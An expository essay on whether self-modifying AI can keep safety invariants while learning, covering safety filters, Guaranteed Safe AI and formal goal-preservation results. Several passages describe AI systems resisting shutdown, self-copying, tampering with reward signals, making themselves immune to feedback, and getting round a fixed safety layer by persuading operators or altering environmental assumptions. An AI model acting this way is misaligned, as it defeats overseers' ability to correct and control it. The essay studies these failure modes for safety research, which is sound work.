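# Whether a self-modifying AI can keep a safety invariant while it learns from its environment

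## What a safety invariant is and how new information can threaten it

A self-modifying AI can change its own program, including its goals and the code that decides on later changes. A safety invariant is a property that must hold when such a system starts and after every step it takes and every change it makes to itself. Programmers have long used invariants to prove ordinary software correct. If a condition holds before a loop begins and each pass through the loop preserves it, then it holds however many times the loop runs. Ordinary software changes its data but not its program, whereas a self-modifying system can rewrite the program that the proof was about. If it also learns from its environment, its rewrites will depend on facts its designers did not have.

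Self-modification is any change a system makes to its own program, weights (the numbers that training sets in a neural network), memory or goals that alters how it will act later. A system's successor is either the modified system or a new system it builds. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, sort today's language-model agents by the layer they rewrite: the prompt, the store of memories and skills, the weights, or the code that calls the model. An agent can therefore modify itself even when its weights are frozen. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) covers only agents that keep the model fixed and revise the software around it.

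Some theorists define self-modification more narrowly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a rule that takes the whole history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Under this definition, a standard learning algorithm always follows the same policy, even though its response to a given situation changes, and self-modification begins only when an action replaces the policy itself. The choice of definition matters less for a safety proof than it seems, so long as the description of the system covers everything that can change.

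A goal is what a system's choices aim at, and a utility function expresses it as a number for each possible history. Everitt and colleagues give each stretch of history a score between 0 and 1, and total utility is the sum of these scores, with later ones counting for less. An invariant, by contrast, holds or fails at each moment, and no gain elsewhere makes up for a failure. A dam operator who maximises expected utility might accept a small risk of flooding in return for enough electricity, a trade that an invariant against flooding rules out.

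### Where the question came from

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He declined to guess what principles the later machines would be built on. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge includes this proviso when he quotes the sentence in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, but Yudkowsky (2013) omits it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

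Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned the proviso into a technical problem. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) listed three requirements for an AI that is good for people, the first of which was to maintain "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system". He thought this was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was finding an invariant that would not lead the AI to wipe out humanity. He later seemed less sure that maintaining an invariant was straightforward. In *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications*, Yudkowsky (2013) wrote that no one knew how to create a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro approached the problem through economics. In *The nature of self-improving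 artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether self-improving systems would still behave as intended after many generations, and went on to argue that most would try to preserve their own goals.

General theory has developed slowly. In *Pondering Invariant Properties of Self-Modifying Systems*, Bukatin (2024) reports finding only one study of the subject besides MIRI's, a little-cited paper from 1995. When he asked on an internet forum, *What is known about invariants in self-modifying systems?*, he was only referred back to MIRI's work on tiling agents, which have no preference for changing certain properties in themselves or their successors. Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, gives a mathematical treatment that he calls semi-formal, and only sketches the proofs. More general results have since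 begun to appear, including *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026), which studies procedures that accept or reject each proposed change.

### The inductive condition

One step of any system has the form

next state = F(state, input)

The state is everything inside the system that can change: its data, memory, goal and program. F is the fixed rule that takes the system from one state to the next. For a computer that rewrites its own software, F is ultimately the hardware, which runs whatever program is in memory. The input is whatever arrives from outside. New information, meaning data that no one could have computed from the earlier state, can enter only through the input.

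An invariant is inductive if it holds in the starting state and if, whenever it holds, it also holds after the next step for every permitted input. Such an invariant holds at every step. Nobody has to predict which inputs will come, because the second condition covers every permitted input. A system can therefore learn things its designers never knew and still keep a property they proved in advance.

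Take a reservoir whose level must stay at or below 10. Each hour a controller picks a release between 0 and 3, and only then does an inflow between 0 and 2 arrive:

next level = level − release + inflow

The largest permitted inflow is 2, so the next level stays within 10 whenever the release is at least (level − 8). At level 10 the controller must release 2, which is within the outlet's capacity, and at level 8 or below it need not release anything. Any controller that meets this bound keeps the invariant forever, without a weather forecast. Controllers that meet it can still differ in when they let water through the turbines, which leaves room for learning.

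If the controller can rewrite its own release rule, the state becomes a pair, the level and the rule in force, and "the level is at most 10" is no longer inductive. A reservoir at level 10 with a rule that releases nothing satisfies the condition now, but an inflow of 1 breaks it within the hour. The invariant must also require that the rule in force releases at least (level − 8) at every level up to 10, and that the controller installs only successors that meet the whole of this enlarged condition. Bukatin calls the last part the transitivity problem: a successor must care about the invariant in its own successors at least as much as the present system does. If levels are whole numbers, checking the release rule is easy, since a fixed procedure can test any proposed rule at the eleven levels from 0 to 10.

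No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, according to a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) applies this theorem to self-modification in which each program determines the next. It proves that, for a certain class of such rules of change, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next step will leave its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. The paper then concludes that no algorithm could tell even for programs already known to be safe, but this does not follow. In the paper's own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the change leaves it answering only one. Every safe program therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts a change of status is correct for all of them.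 The stronger conclusion is true for some other rules of change.

Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges that neither version shows that self-modifying systems are unsafe. Neither version rules out proving an invariant for one particular design, either. Yudkowsky (2006) illustrates this with computer chips. No one can predict whether an arbitrary circuit multiplies numbers, but engineers build chips that reliably do because they restrict themselves to designs they understand.

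### Program, goal, behaviour and outcome

People who want a system to "stay the same" may mean its program text, the content of its goal, its behaviour, or the outcomes it produces. One of these can easily change while another stays the same.

If the reservoir's program contains the line "keep the reading at or below 10" and a technician replaces a gauge marked in metres with one marked in feet, the program's goal changes even though its text does not. The text can also change without changing the goal, as when a system swaps a slow calculation for a faster one with identical results. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that safety concerns what a system does and cannot be read off its source code.

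A system with a constant goal should still change its behaviour as it learns. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there. The diamond is actually in box B, and once Fred learns this he asks for box B, though he still wants the diamond. A safeguard that held him to his first choice would have kept him from getting it. An observer also cannot conclude from a system's steady behaviour that its goal has stayed the same. Everitt and colleagues note that, without self-modification, every policy is optimal for some utility function, namely one that gives the highest utility to whatever the policy does.

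Outcomes depend on the rest of the world as well as on a system's behaviour. The same release rule that keeps a reservoir within bounds in a normal year may let it overflow in a wet one. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, aimed for AI whose motivations are "reliably stable under self-improvement", but the first point in its summary of the idea was that nobody can guarantee final outcomes. Designers can often prove a statement about behaviour, then derive one about outcomes by adding an assumption about the environment. The reservoir proof does this by assuming that inflow never exceeds 2.

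A goal can also be perfectly stable and dangerous. Yudkowsky imagines an AI with the fixed aim of making people smile that covers the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses the example of a chess-playing robot because chess seems harmless. He argues that if its designers are careless, the robot will resist being unplugged, because it cannot play chess when switched off, and will break into other machines to copy itself. The better such a system protects its goal, the harder it is to correct. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their own theorem on goal preservation is not reassuring if the agent's goal was bad from the start.

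### Changes a system chooses and changes it undergoes

Self-modification can be deliberate or accidental. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, rewrites its code only after proving that the rewrite is beneficial. Everitt and colleagues mention a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer, which changes its future policy just as a deliberate edit would. Omohundro describes a book-loving agent that acquires the goal of burning books, either through a random mutation or at the suggestion of an arsonist.

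Arguments that an agent will want to keep its goal apply directly only to changes it chooses. At most, they give it a reason to guard against changes it doesn't choose, and it may fail to prevent them. In the formula for a single step, a chosen change is part of what F does with the present state. A hacker's edit or a burst of radiation comes in with the input, so a proof covers it only if the set of permitted inputs includes it. Few proofs could hold with such inputs permitted. If the permitted inputs include replacing the release rule with an arbitrary one, no condition on the old rule can keep the reservoir safe.

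Learning falls between the two, because an agent that updates its weights on what users write may have chosen the update method, but the users supply the content. The agent may also choose a change that limits how later information can affect it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent free to alter its own learning components may make itself resistant to future updates, so that human feedback still arrives but no longer has any effect.

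### Three kinds of new information

A system's model already allows for most of what the system learns. The reservoir's controller did not know that this hour's inflow would be 1.7, but the proof covers every inflow up to 2. Over the years, the controller might find that inflows peak in April and rewrite its release rule to match. As long as each new rule satisfies the bound of (level − 8), none of this learning threatens the invariant.

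New information may instead show that the model is wrong. Suppose inflows can reach 3. At level 10, the old rule lets the controller release as little as 2, so an inflow of 3 could raise the level to 11. Switching to a stricter rule that releases at least (level − 7) would keep the level from passing 10, but only if the controller switches in time. If the inflow of 3 is the first sign that the model is wrong, the level may pass 10 before the controller can revise its rule. Civil engineers handle this problem by leaving a safety margin, as Yudkowsky points out for bridges. The controller would have had one if it had routinely released more than the proof required.

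If inflow can reach 4, no margin is enough, because the level can rise by 1 every hour even at full release. A reservoir at level 5 can reach 11 in six hours. No controller can guarantee the invariant, whatever it learns and however it rewrites itself. The remaining options are to widen the outlet, raise the dam, or adopt a weaker invariant.

The guarantee also depends on assumptions less visible than the one about inflow. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) lists several that guarantees for robots depend on, including correct estimates of the current state, actuators that work as intended, and short delays. Similar assumptions apply to the reservoir. If the gauge reads 1 too low, it shows 9 when the level is 10, so the controller may release only 1 and the level can reach 11. An outlet that jams at 1 has the same effect. In both cases the proof is still mathematically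 valid, but its assumptions don't match the real reservoir.

Finally, new information can bear on the goal itself. Suppose officials chose the limit of 10 because they believed that a nearby road floods above it, and a new survey finds that the road floods at 9. Even with normal inflows and an accurate gauge, a level of 9.5 would satisfy the invariant and flood the road. Researchers differ on whether the system should be able to change the limit. Gumbau Mezquita would keep the safety property fixed by design, arguing that a criterion that adjusted itself to the system would certify anything. Bukatin thinks that nobody can write down the right invariants once and for all, so a fair process for refining them must survive instead. Goertzel also considers letting goals evolve, but at a limited pace.

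The objection to a self-adjusting criterion is sound, but it does not apply to every revision. Lowering the limit from 10 to 9 preserves the old guarantee, because a level that is at most 9 is also at most 10, and the outlet is large enough to keep the water at or below 9. If the survey behind that change is mistaken, some electricity is lost. But if the system raises the limit to 12 because a survey supports it, it abandons the old guarantee, and the road floods if the survey is wrong or forged.

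## Guarantees that hold for every expected input

The reservoir proof relies on a limit on the inflow instead of a forecast. Control theory, the mathematics of using feedback to steer machines and other systems, has used this kind of argument for more than fifty years. *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes* (Bertsekas and Rhodes, 1971) studies how to keep a system inside a chosen region despite disturbances. *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control* (Bertsekas, 1972) examines when a controller can do this forever. Its analysis requires only the set of values the disturbances could take, not their probabilities.

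### Finding the largest safe set

A set of states is a robust invariant set if, from every state in it, the controller has an action that keeps the next state in the set whatever disturbance follows. The controller must act before it sees the disturbance, so the same action has to work for every disturbance. For the original reservoir, the levels from 0 to 10 form such a set, because at each level the controller can release enough water to make room for an inflow of 2.

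The states that look safe now often do not form a robust invariant set, because from some of them no action can rule out a later failure. Suppose inflow can reach 3 each hour and the outlet gate opens slowly, so the release can rise by at most 1 each hour, up to 3. A reservoir at level 8 with its gate shut is within the limit of 10. But the controller can release only 1 in the first hour, so the level may reach 10, and only 2 in the second, so the level may reach 11.

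The standard method for finding such traps starts with every state that meets the safety condition. Each pass deletes the states from which no action guarantees that the next state is still in the set, and the method stops when a pass deletes nothing. For the slow gate, a state consists of the level and the last hour's release. In whole numbers, these are the highest levels that survive:

| Last hour's release | At the start | After pass 1 | After pass 2 |
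|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 or 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

A third pass changes nothing, so the last column is the answer. While the gate is shut, the level must stay at or below 7, a limit that was not in the original condition. If inflow can reach 4, the passes eventually remove every state, which proves that no controller can keep the invariant.

*Real-Time Synthesis of Robust Controlled Invariant Sets for Monotone Systems* (Sonmez, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a class of systems with finitely many states, the method always stops and finds the largest robust invariant set. It stops because a finite set can shrink only finitely many times. It finds the largest set because every state in a robust invariant set has an action that keeps the system in that set, so no pass can delete that state.

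The method can fail when there are infinitely many states. Bertsekas constructed examples in which a controller can keep the system safe for any number of steps fixed in advance, but not forever. He also gave a condition that excludes such cases. Stopping the method early is also risky, because the set is still too large at that point. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) therefore presents a second method that approximates the largest set from the inside.

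New information may change the set of possible disturbances. *Characterization, Verification and Computation of Robust Controlled Invariants for Monotone Dynamical Systems* (Saoud and Arcak, 2023) shows that the old set is still robustly invariant if the disturbances turn out to be smaller than assumed or the controller gains new actions. Larger disturbances require a new calculation, which can now be fast. In a demonstration by Sonmez and colleagues, a car turns left across oncoming traffic, and its computer recalculates the safe set over ten billion states in under a tenth of a second whenever an oncoming car's measured speed changes enough. The demonstration has no formal guarantee, because the method penalizes the controller for planning to leave the safe set but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

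Speed does not help if the system is already outside the new set. With the slow gate shut, level 9 is safe as long as inflow cannot exceed 2. If the operators then learn that inflow can reach 3, the highest safe level with the gate shut drops to 7, and a reservoir already at 9 may overflow whatever the controller does next.

### A fixed layer around a changing system

Bertsekas pointed out that the calculation yields a collection of controllers. In each state, any action that is sure to keep the system in the set is acceptable. Engineers can therefore let an unverified program choose the actions and put a small verified layer between that program and the machine. The layer passes on safe actions and replaces any other with a safe one. Control engineers call such a layer a safety filter, and computer scientists call it a shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) describes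 the two traditions as counterparts. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that a filter can add guarantees to any controller, including a learned one.

For the original reservoir, with its fast gate and inflows of up to 2, the layer needs only one line:

actual release = the larger of (proposed release) and (level − 8)

The controller can now rewrite its release rule every night, replace itself with a neural network trained on satellite images, or even try to flood the road. None of this requires a new proof as long as the layer, gauge and outlet work and the inflow stays within its limit. With the layer in place, the proof holds for every proposal, whatever its source, so the invariant no longer has to cover the rule in force and the way the controller chooses its successors. The survey *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022) observes that researchers in formal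 methods usually treat the AI as a black box that might be hostile.

A system that stays safe may still fail at its task. In the simulations of *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), many filtered trajectories avoided the obstacles but stopped at the edges of them instead of reaching the target. Training the controller and the filter together, under conditions that preserve the safe set, reduced the problem.

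### Reinforcement learning under a proof

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) built a layer of this kind for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. They started with a model of the machine and its surroundings, including the equations of motion, and a list of the control choices allowed in each situation. They then used a theorem prover to show that the safety condition holds for any sequence of allowed choices, however long.

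They then derive two checks that run while the program learns. The controller monitor tests whether a proposed action is allowed, and the model monitor tests whether the machine's last movement fits the equations. Their theorem guarantees that every state the learner reaches is safe, even during training, provided the model describes the environment accurately.

Fulton and Platzer tried the method on a simulated car that follows another, and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning from 12,848 starting positions. After 100,000 training steps, the ordinary learner crashed from 10,492 of these positions. The proof kept the protected learner from crashing at all, but that learner fell so far behind that it lost the lead car from 12,375 positions. It followed steadily from the other 473, compared with 72 for the ordinary learner.

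If the last movement contradicts the model, the method lets the learner take any action until a movement fits the model again. Fulton and Platzer tested this by shifting the gap between the cars by 2 units with a probability of 5%. The protected learner crashed from between 3 and 7 starting positions, depending on how long it had trained, while the ordinary learner crashed from more than 10,500. A variant that rewards the learner for returning to situations the model describes reduced the number of starting positions that led to a crash from 41 to 34 when the probability of a shift was 50%. The safety theorem does not cover any of these runs, so the low numbers are experimental results for one small simulation.

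Lifting the restriction makes sense if the model may be wrong about which actions are safe, for example because a damaged brake pulls the car into the next lane. It makes little sense for the reservoir. An inflow of 3 contradicts a model that allows at most 2, so the controller would be free to release nothing while the water was rising. Larger inflows require it to release more than the old minimum.

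### Proofs that leave room for measurements

A better way to handle an uncertain model is to prove safety for many models at once. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did this for several possible models of the environment. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, extended the idea to models with unknown quantities that the system estimates as it runs.

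One example is a train that must stop before a certain point, although its exact braking rate is unknown. At speed v, with a braking rate of at least b, it needs a distance of at most v²/(2b) to stop. The layer lets the train accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards. At 20 metres per second and a guaranteed rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, the train needs at most 400 metres. If measurements later establish a rate of at least 1 metre per second squared, it needs at most 200. Because the proof treats b as a variable, the layer can use the new value without a new proof.

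The designers must show that a better estimate never makes a state unsafe if it previously counted as safe. They must also state the safety condition without using the system's current estimates. Learning can then change how close the train may come to the stopping point, but not the rule that it must stop there.

Measurements are noisy, so the estimate of b may be too high. The guarantee therefore allows a small total probability of failure, such as one in a million, and each new estimate uses up part of it. When too little is left, the layer ignores the proposed update. The learner may decide how to divide this probability among the estimates and how much weight to give each measurement, but it must decide without looking at the measured values. The layer also never reuses a measurement in a later control cycle. Without these rules, the learner could measure the brakes ten times, keep the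 most favorable result, and gain more freedom than the evidence supports.

This design works well when the environment is less dangerous than the designers allowed for. A reservoir could start with the release required for inflows of up to 3, then relax that requirement if good evidence showed that inflows never exceed 2. If inflows can reach 4, no model in the family is correct and the guarantee does not apply.

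Other researchers let the layer itself learn. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) train a filter to avoid both failures and regions where the system's model is uncertain. The filter becomes less cautious as the model improves. In two simulated tasks, it led to about a hundredth as many failures as established methods. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) use a learned filter's past errors to adjust how readily it intervenes, and describe the result as a soft guarantee rather than a hard one. A learned layer can handle machines too complicated for the exact calculation, but a proof would also have to cover the changes in the layer.

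### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach to AI in general. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. In the reservoir example, the equation for the level and the limit on inflow are the world model, and "at most 10" is the specification. The approach does not depend on how the AI was built, so in principle the AI can change itself freely if the verifier must approve everything it does.

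The world model is the hardest part to extend. People are too complicated to predict in detail, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying a set of actions each person might take and proving safety for every action in the set, as the reservoir proof does for every inflow up to 2. Safety is harder to prove for a larger set, but it is easier to believe that people will stay within it.

Some critics think the world is too complex for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this bound falls to about 37% after a thousand steps. Someone must also justify the value of ε, which is hard for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

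They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This is plausible, but a safety proof needs a model that people can check, and the paper itself ranks an opaque learned simulator second from the bottom on its scale of world models. Their most convincing reply is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research area and says that they "remain challenging to construct".

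Dalrymple and colleagues expect some models to fail, and suggest monitoring the system for signs of this. Fulton and Platzer give the learner more freedom when the model fails, but Dalrymple and colleagues would take control away from it. Switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic would be dangerous, so a trusted backup must bring the car to a safe state. In their example, the backup has a less demanding specification and assumes less about the road. A reservoir's backup could open the outlet fully, which requires no estimate of the inflow. Handing control to a backup is the best response available, but it fails if the first sign of trouble comes too late.

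### Can the layer stay fixed?

All of these guarantees assume that the system cannot change the layer that restrains it. Goertzel doubts that this is realistic for AI at or above human level. He argues that the adaptable parts of a system will often work around the fixed ones. If the system deals with people and other AIs, it can also ask them, bribe them or negotiate with them to change the parts it cannot change itself. He would rather make the system want to manage its goals sensibly. He presents his doubt as a strong feeling and does not prove that fixed parts must fail.

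His first objection is wrong about the reservoir's release. If the only connection to the outlet runs through the layer, no proposal can bring the release below the minimum, however clever the controller is. But the controller could get around the layer by breaking the assumption about inflow. It could write to the operator of an upstream dam and ask for more water. If inflow then rose to 4, the road would flood even though the layer worked perfectly.

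The best reply is to make the layer responsible for only a few physical quantities that the system can influence only through it. Dalrymple and colleagues list early uses of this kind, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens, or AI chips that work only in a certain place or for a limited time. If a synthesiser's check examines every sequence before the machine makes it, the check needs a correct list of dangerous sequences but not a model of the whole world. It cannot stop someone from using another machine.

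The layer also needs physical protection. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) places its shield outside the learned system, but separate software still runs on hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the underlying hardware. They suggest extending the proofs down to the chips and sensors, and building devices that erase their secret keys when someone tampers with them. Bukatin adds that people can make mistakes in the verification itself, and proposes backing up proofs with testing, runtime checks and redundancy.

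None of this addresses Goertzel's point about persuasion, because some people need the authority to change the layer. If a survey finds that the road floods at 9, a layer that nobody can alter will keep allowing a level of 10. If the operators can alter it, the controller may talk them into raising the limit to 12. The operators could reduce this danger by making the limit hard to raise but easy to lower, as long as a safe release still exists at every permitted level. The controller would then have to persuade several people instead of one, which is harder but still possible.

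Some harms do not correspond to any quantity that a layer could limit. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on who receives it and what they do with it, so a layer that checked each answer would need a very detailed model of the world.

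## Why an agent that learns might keep its goal

An agent that does not want to change its goal does not need a layer to stop it. Everitt and colleagues expect this lack of desire to be more robust than a barrier, because designers would struggle to keep a highly intelligent agent from finding ways to modify itself. Like Goertzel, Omohundro expects a capable system to work around such barriers, but he also argues that nearly every such system would choose not to change its goal.

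### Omohundro's argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that self-improvement would lead almost all systems to protect their utility functions. The argument assumes that an agent uses its current utility function to rank its options by expected utility, that replacing this function is one of those options, and that the agent can predict the result. A successor with a different function would pursue the new goal and usually serve the current one less well, so the agent would usually keep its current function.

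*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot that would resist being made to value checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a machine that wants only paperclips and considers whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It still wants paperclips while it considers this, so it asks which goal would lead to more paperclips.

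Learning does not disturb this reasoning, because beliefs and goals enter the calculation separately. After a history h, the agent values an action a by adding up, over all possible outcomes:

expected utility of a = Σ P(outcome given h and a) × U(outcome)

P is the agent's belief and U is its utility function. A new observation becomes part of h and updates P by Bayes' rule, but it does not change U.

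Suppose the reservoir's controller maximises expected utility instead of obeying an invariant. Each evening it either holds the water back or releases it. Holding scores 10 on a dry night and 0 on a stormy one, when the road floods. Releasing scores 6 either way. Storms come on 20% of nights, so holding has an expected score of 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the controller holds. One evening the barometer falls, which it does before 84% of storms and 9% of dry nights. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a storm rises to 0.168 / (0.168 + 0.072) = 0.7. The expected score for holding drops to 3, so the controller releases. The barometer reading has changed the controller's best action but not the score it assigns to each outcome.

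A power company offers the controller an update that would make its goal count only electricity, so that holding scores 10 even if the road floods. The updated controller would hold every night, which is worth 8 a night on average by the present goal. If the controller keeps its goal, it will release on the 24% of nights when the barometer falls and hold on the others, which is worth 8.72, so it refuses the update. Without a barometer, it would hold every night under either goal, and the update would not lower its expected score. The controller has a reason to protect its goal because it expects information that it would act on differently under the two goals.

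### Three agents and one offer

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next step. If the agent selects its current one again, it has not modified itself. The agent can make any modification at any time, which overstates what real agents can do, so a proof that it makes no harmful change also covers less capable agents.

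To value a modification, the agent needs a utility function to score the future and a prediction of which policy will act in it. Everitt and colleagues define three agents that differ in these two respects. If the reservoir's controller were each of them in turn, it would value the power company's update as follows:

| Agent | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it expects to act | Keep the goal | Change the goal | Response |
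|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force at the time | Either | 8.72 | 10 | Accepts |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | 8.72 | 8.72 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The successor's | 8.72 | 8 | Declines |

The hedonistic agent wants its future self to be satisfied, whatever that self then values. Everitt and colleagues prove that the optimal choice for this agent is to adopt a utility function that gives every history the top score. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface and discovers that a bug lets it replace its utility function with the constant 1. A hedonistic agent would use the bug, and would then have no reason to play well. At worst, it would care only about surviving to keep its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop. Everitt and colleagues think designers could easily build such an agent by mistake,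 since many AI systems learn by maximising reward.

If designers assume that an agent's actions affect only the outside world, they get an ignorant agent. It judges the future by its present goal, but it expects to keep following its present policy no matter what it does to itself. It has no incentive to adopt a new goal, but it could also wreck its own circuits because it doesn't foresee how the damage would change its later actions.

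For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that if the first policy is optimal, every later policy the agent installs will choose actions as good, by the original utility function, as the first policy would have chosen. The proof is an induction like the one for the reservoir invariant. Suppose the current policy acts optimally by the original utility function, and that part of each action is selecting the next policy. If it selected a policy that would do worse after some possible observation, the whole action would have lower expected utility than if the agent had gone back to its first policy. The action would then not be optimal, which contradicts the assumption. So the next policy must also act optimally, and the same argument applies to every policy after it.

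The theorem holds for every sequence of observations in the model, including very unlikely ones. It also allows useful rewrites, such as a faster way to compute the same decisions. But it applies to a particular design, and an intelligent agent of another design may behave differently. Everitt and colleagues conclude that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on whether it anticipates the effects of self-modification and judges them by its current utility function.

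Some philosophers deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because it can pursue the old goal until the change and no longer has that goal afterwards. A realistic agent would still decline the change, because it compares the two futures while it has the old goal. However, this describes only one kind of agent and does not prove that every rational agent must do the same. The objection therefore weakens the prediction that any sufficiently intelligent system will protect its goal, but it does not affect the theorem.

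### What the proofs assume

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, presents an earlier result of this kind, which he first published in 2012. After each history, his agent chooses an action together with the policy it will use next, and it picks the pair with the highest expected utility. Hibbard's Proposition 8.1 concludes that the agent will never choose to modify itself, under three conditions:

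- The environment can reach the agent only through its observations and actions.
- The agent has enough computing power to calculate the expected utilities exactly.
- It changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. A strictly better policy would have to do strictly better after at least one possible observation. But the agent already chooses the best available pair after every observation, so no such policy exists.

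Everitt and colleagues drop the third condition. Hibbard's agent settles ties in favour of staying as it is, so his proof shows that one optimal policy never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues prove that all optimal policies are safe in this respect, however they settle ties. They also observe that Hibbard's statement is true of ignorant agents, which can avoid harming themselves only because a tie-breaking rule favours doing nothing.

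Hibbard also explains why learning does not have to pass the same test as a change of goal. An agent can judge a new utility function by using its present model to predict what would happen. It cannot judge a more accurate model that way, because the less accurate one would be making the predictions. It has to use its record of past actions and observations instead. Hibbard therefore makes updating the model part of the agent's definition, not something it chooses to do to gain utility. Similarly, the reservoir's controller bases its figures for the barometer on past nights, not on whether believing them would bring it more electricity.

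Hibbard's first condition and an assumption in Everitt and colleagues' model both rule out an environment that responds to the agent's goal. Under either one, no one can read the agent's utility function and treat the agent better or worse because of it.

The theorem covers the utility function but not its inputs. As Everitt and colleagues note, a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chessboard program so that it reports wins. Omohundro thinks designers can avoid this by stating the goal in terms of the world. A robot that wants a high number in its win counter can raise the number directly, but one that wants to win games gains nothing by doing so. It is hard, though, to write a utility function that refers to the games rather than the signals that report them.

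A realistic agent might also keep its goal but stop learning. An agent sometimes has to try actions that look worse in order to find out whether its world model is wrong, and designers can make it do so by building in random exploration. Everitt and colleagues point out that exploration usually lowers expected utility according to the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may remove it. The agent would then pursue the right goal without ever discovering that its model is wrong.

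The theorem also may not cover observations that the agent considers impossible. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, say that it holds only with probability one and not in every case. The two are equivalent if the agent's beliefs give every observation some positive probability, as both papers assume. Without that assumption, a controller that is certain it will never have a barometer expects to lose nothing by accepting the power company's update. If someone later installs a barometer, the updated controller will detect approaching storms and still hold the water.

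### When the agent optimises imperfectly

No real agent finds the best action every time. Tětek and colleagues keep the same model but allow the agent to fall short of the best achievable expected utility by up to ε. Each step gives a utility of at most 1, which is multiplied by a discount factor γ for every further step into the future, so the expected utility from any point onwards is at most 1/(1 − γ).

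Tětek and colleagues compare the policy in force at step t with what the original policy would achieve from that step on. The average loss is at most

the smaller of ε / γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99, the maximum is 100. Suppose ε is 0.1, a thousandth of that. The limit on the loss is 0.1 at the first step, 0.27 at step 101 and about 15 at step 501. By step 689, it has reached 100, so the agent may be achieving nothing.

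Discounting makes this possible. If an agent acts perfectly for 688 steps and then scores 0 forever, its loss as seen from the first step is 100 × 0.99^688, or just under 0.1, so it counts as nearly optimal. This could happen through a chain of successors, each of which selects the next. Tětek and colleagues use such a chain to prove that their limit is nearly exact. With heavier discounting (γ = 0.9) and an error of the same relative size, the agent can be scoring 0 by step 67.

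"The policy in force is optimal" is an inductive invariant, but "the policy in force is within ε of optimal" is not. A policy within ε of optimal can select a successor that is, on average, as much as ε/γ short of optimal, so the permitted error grows at every step unless ε is zero.

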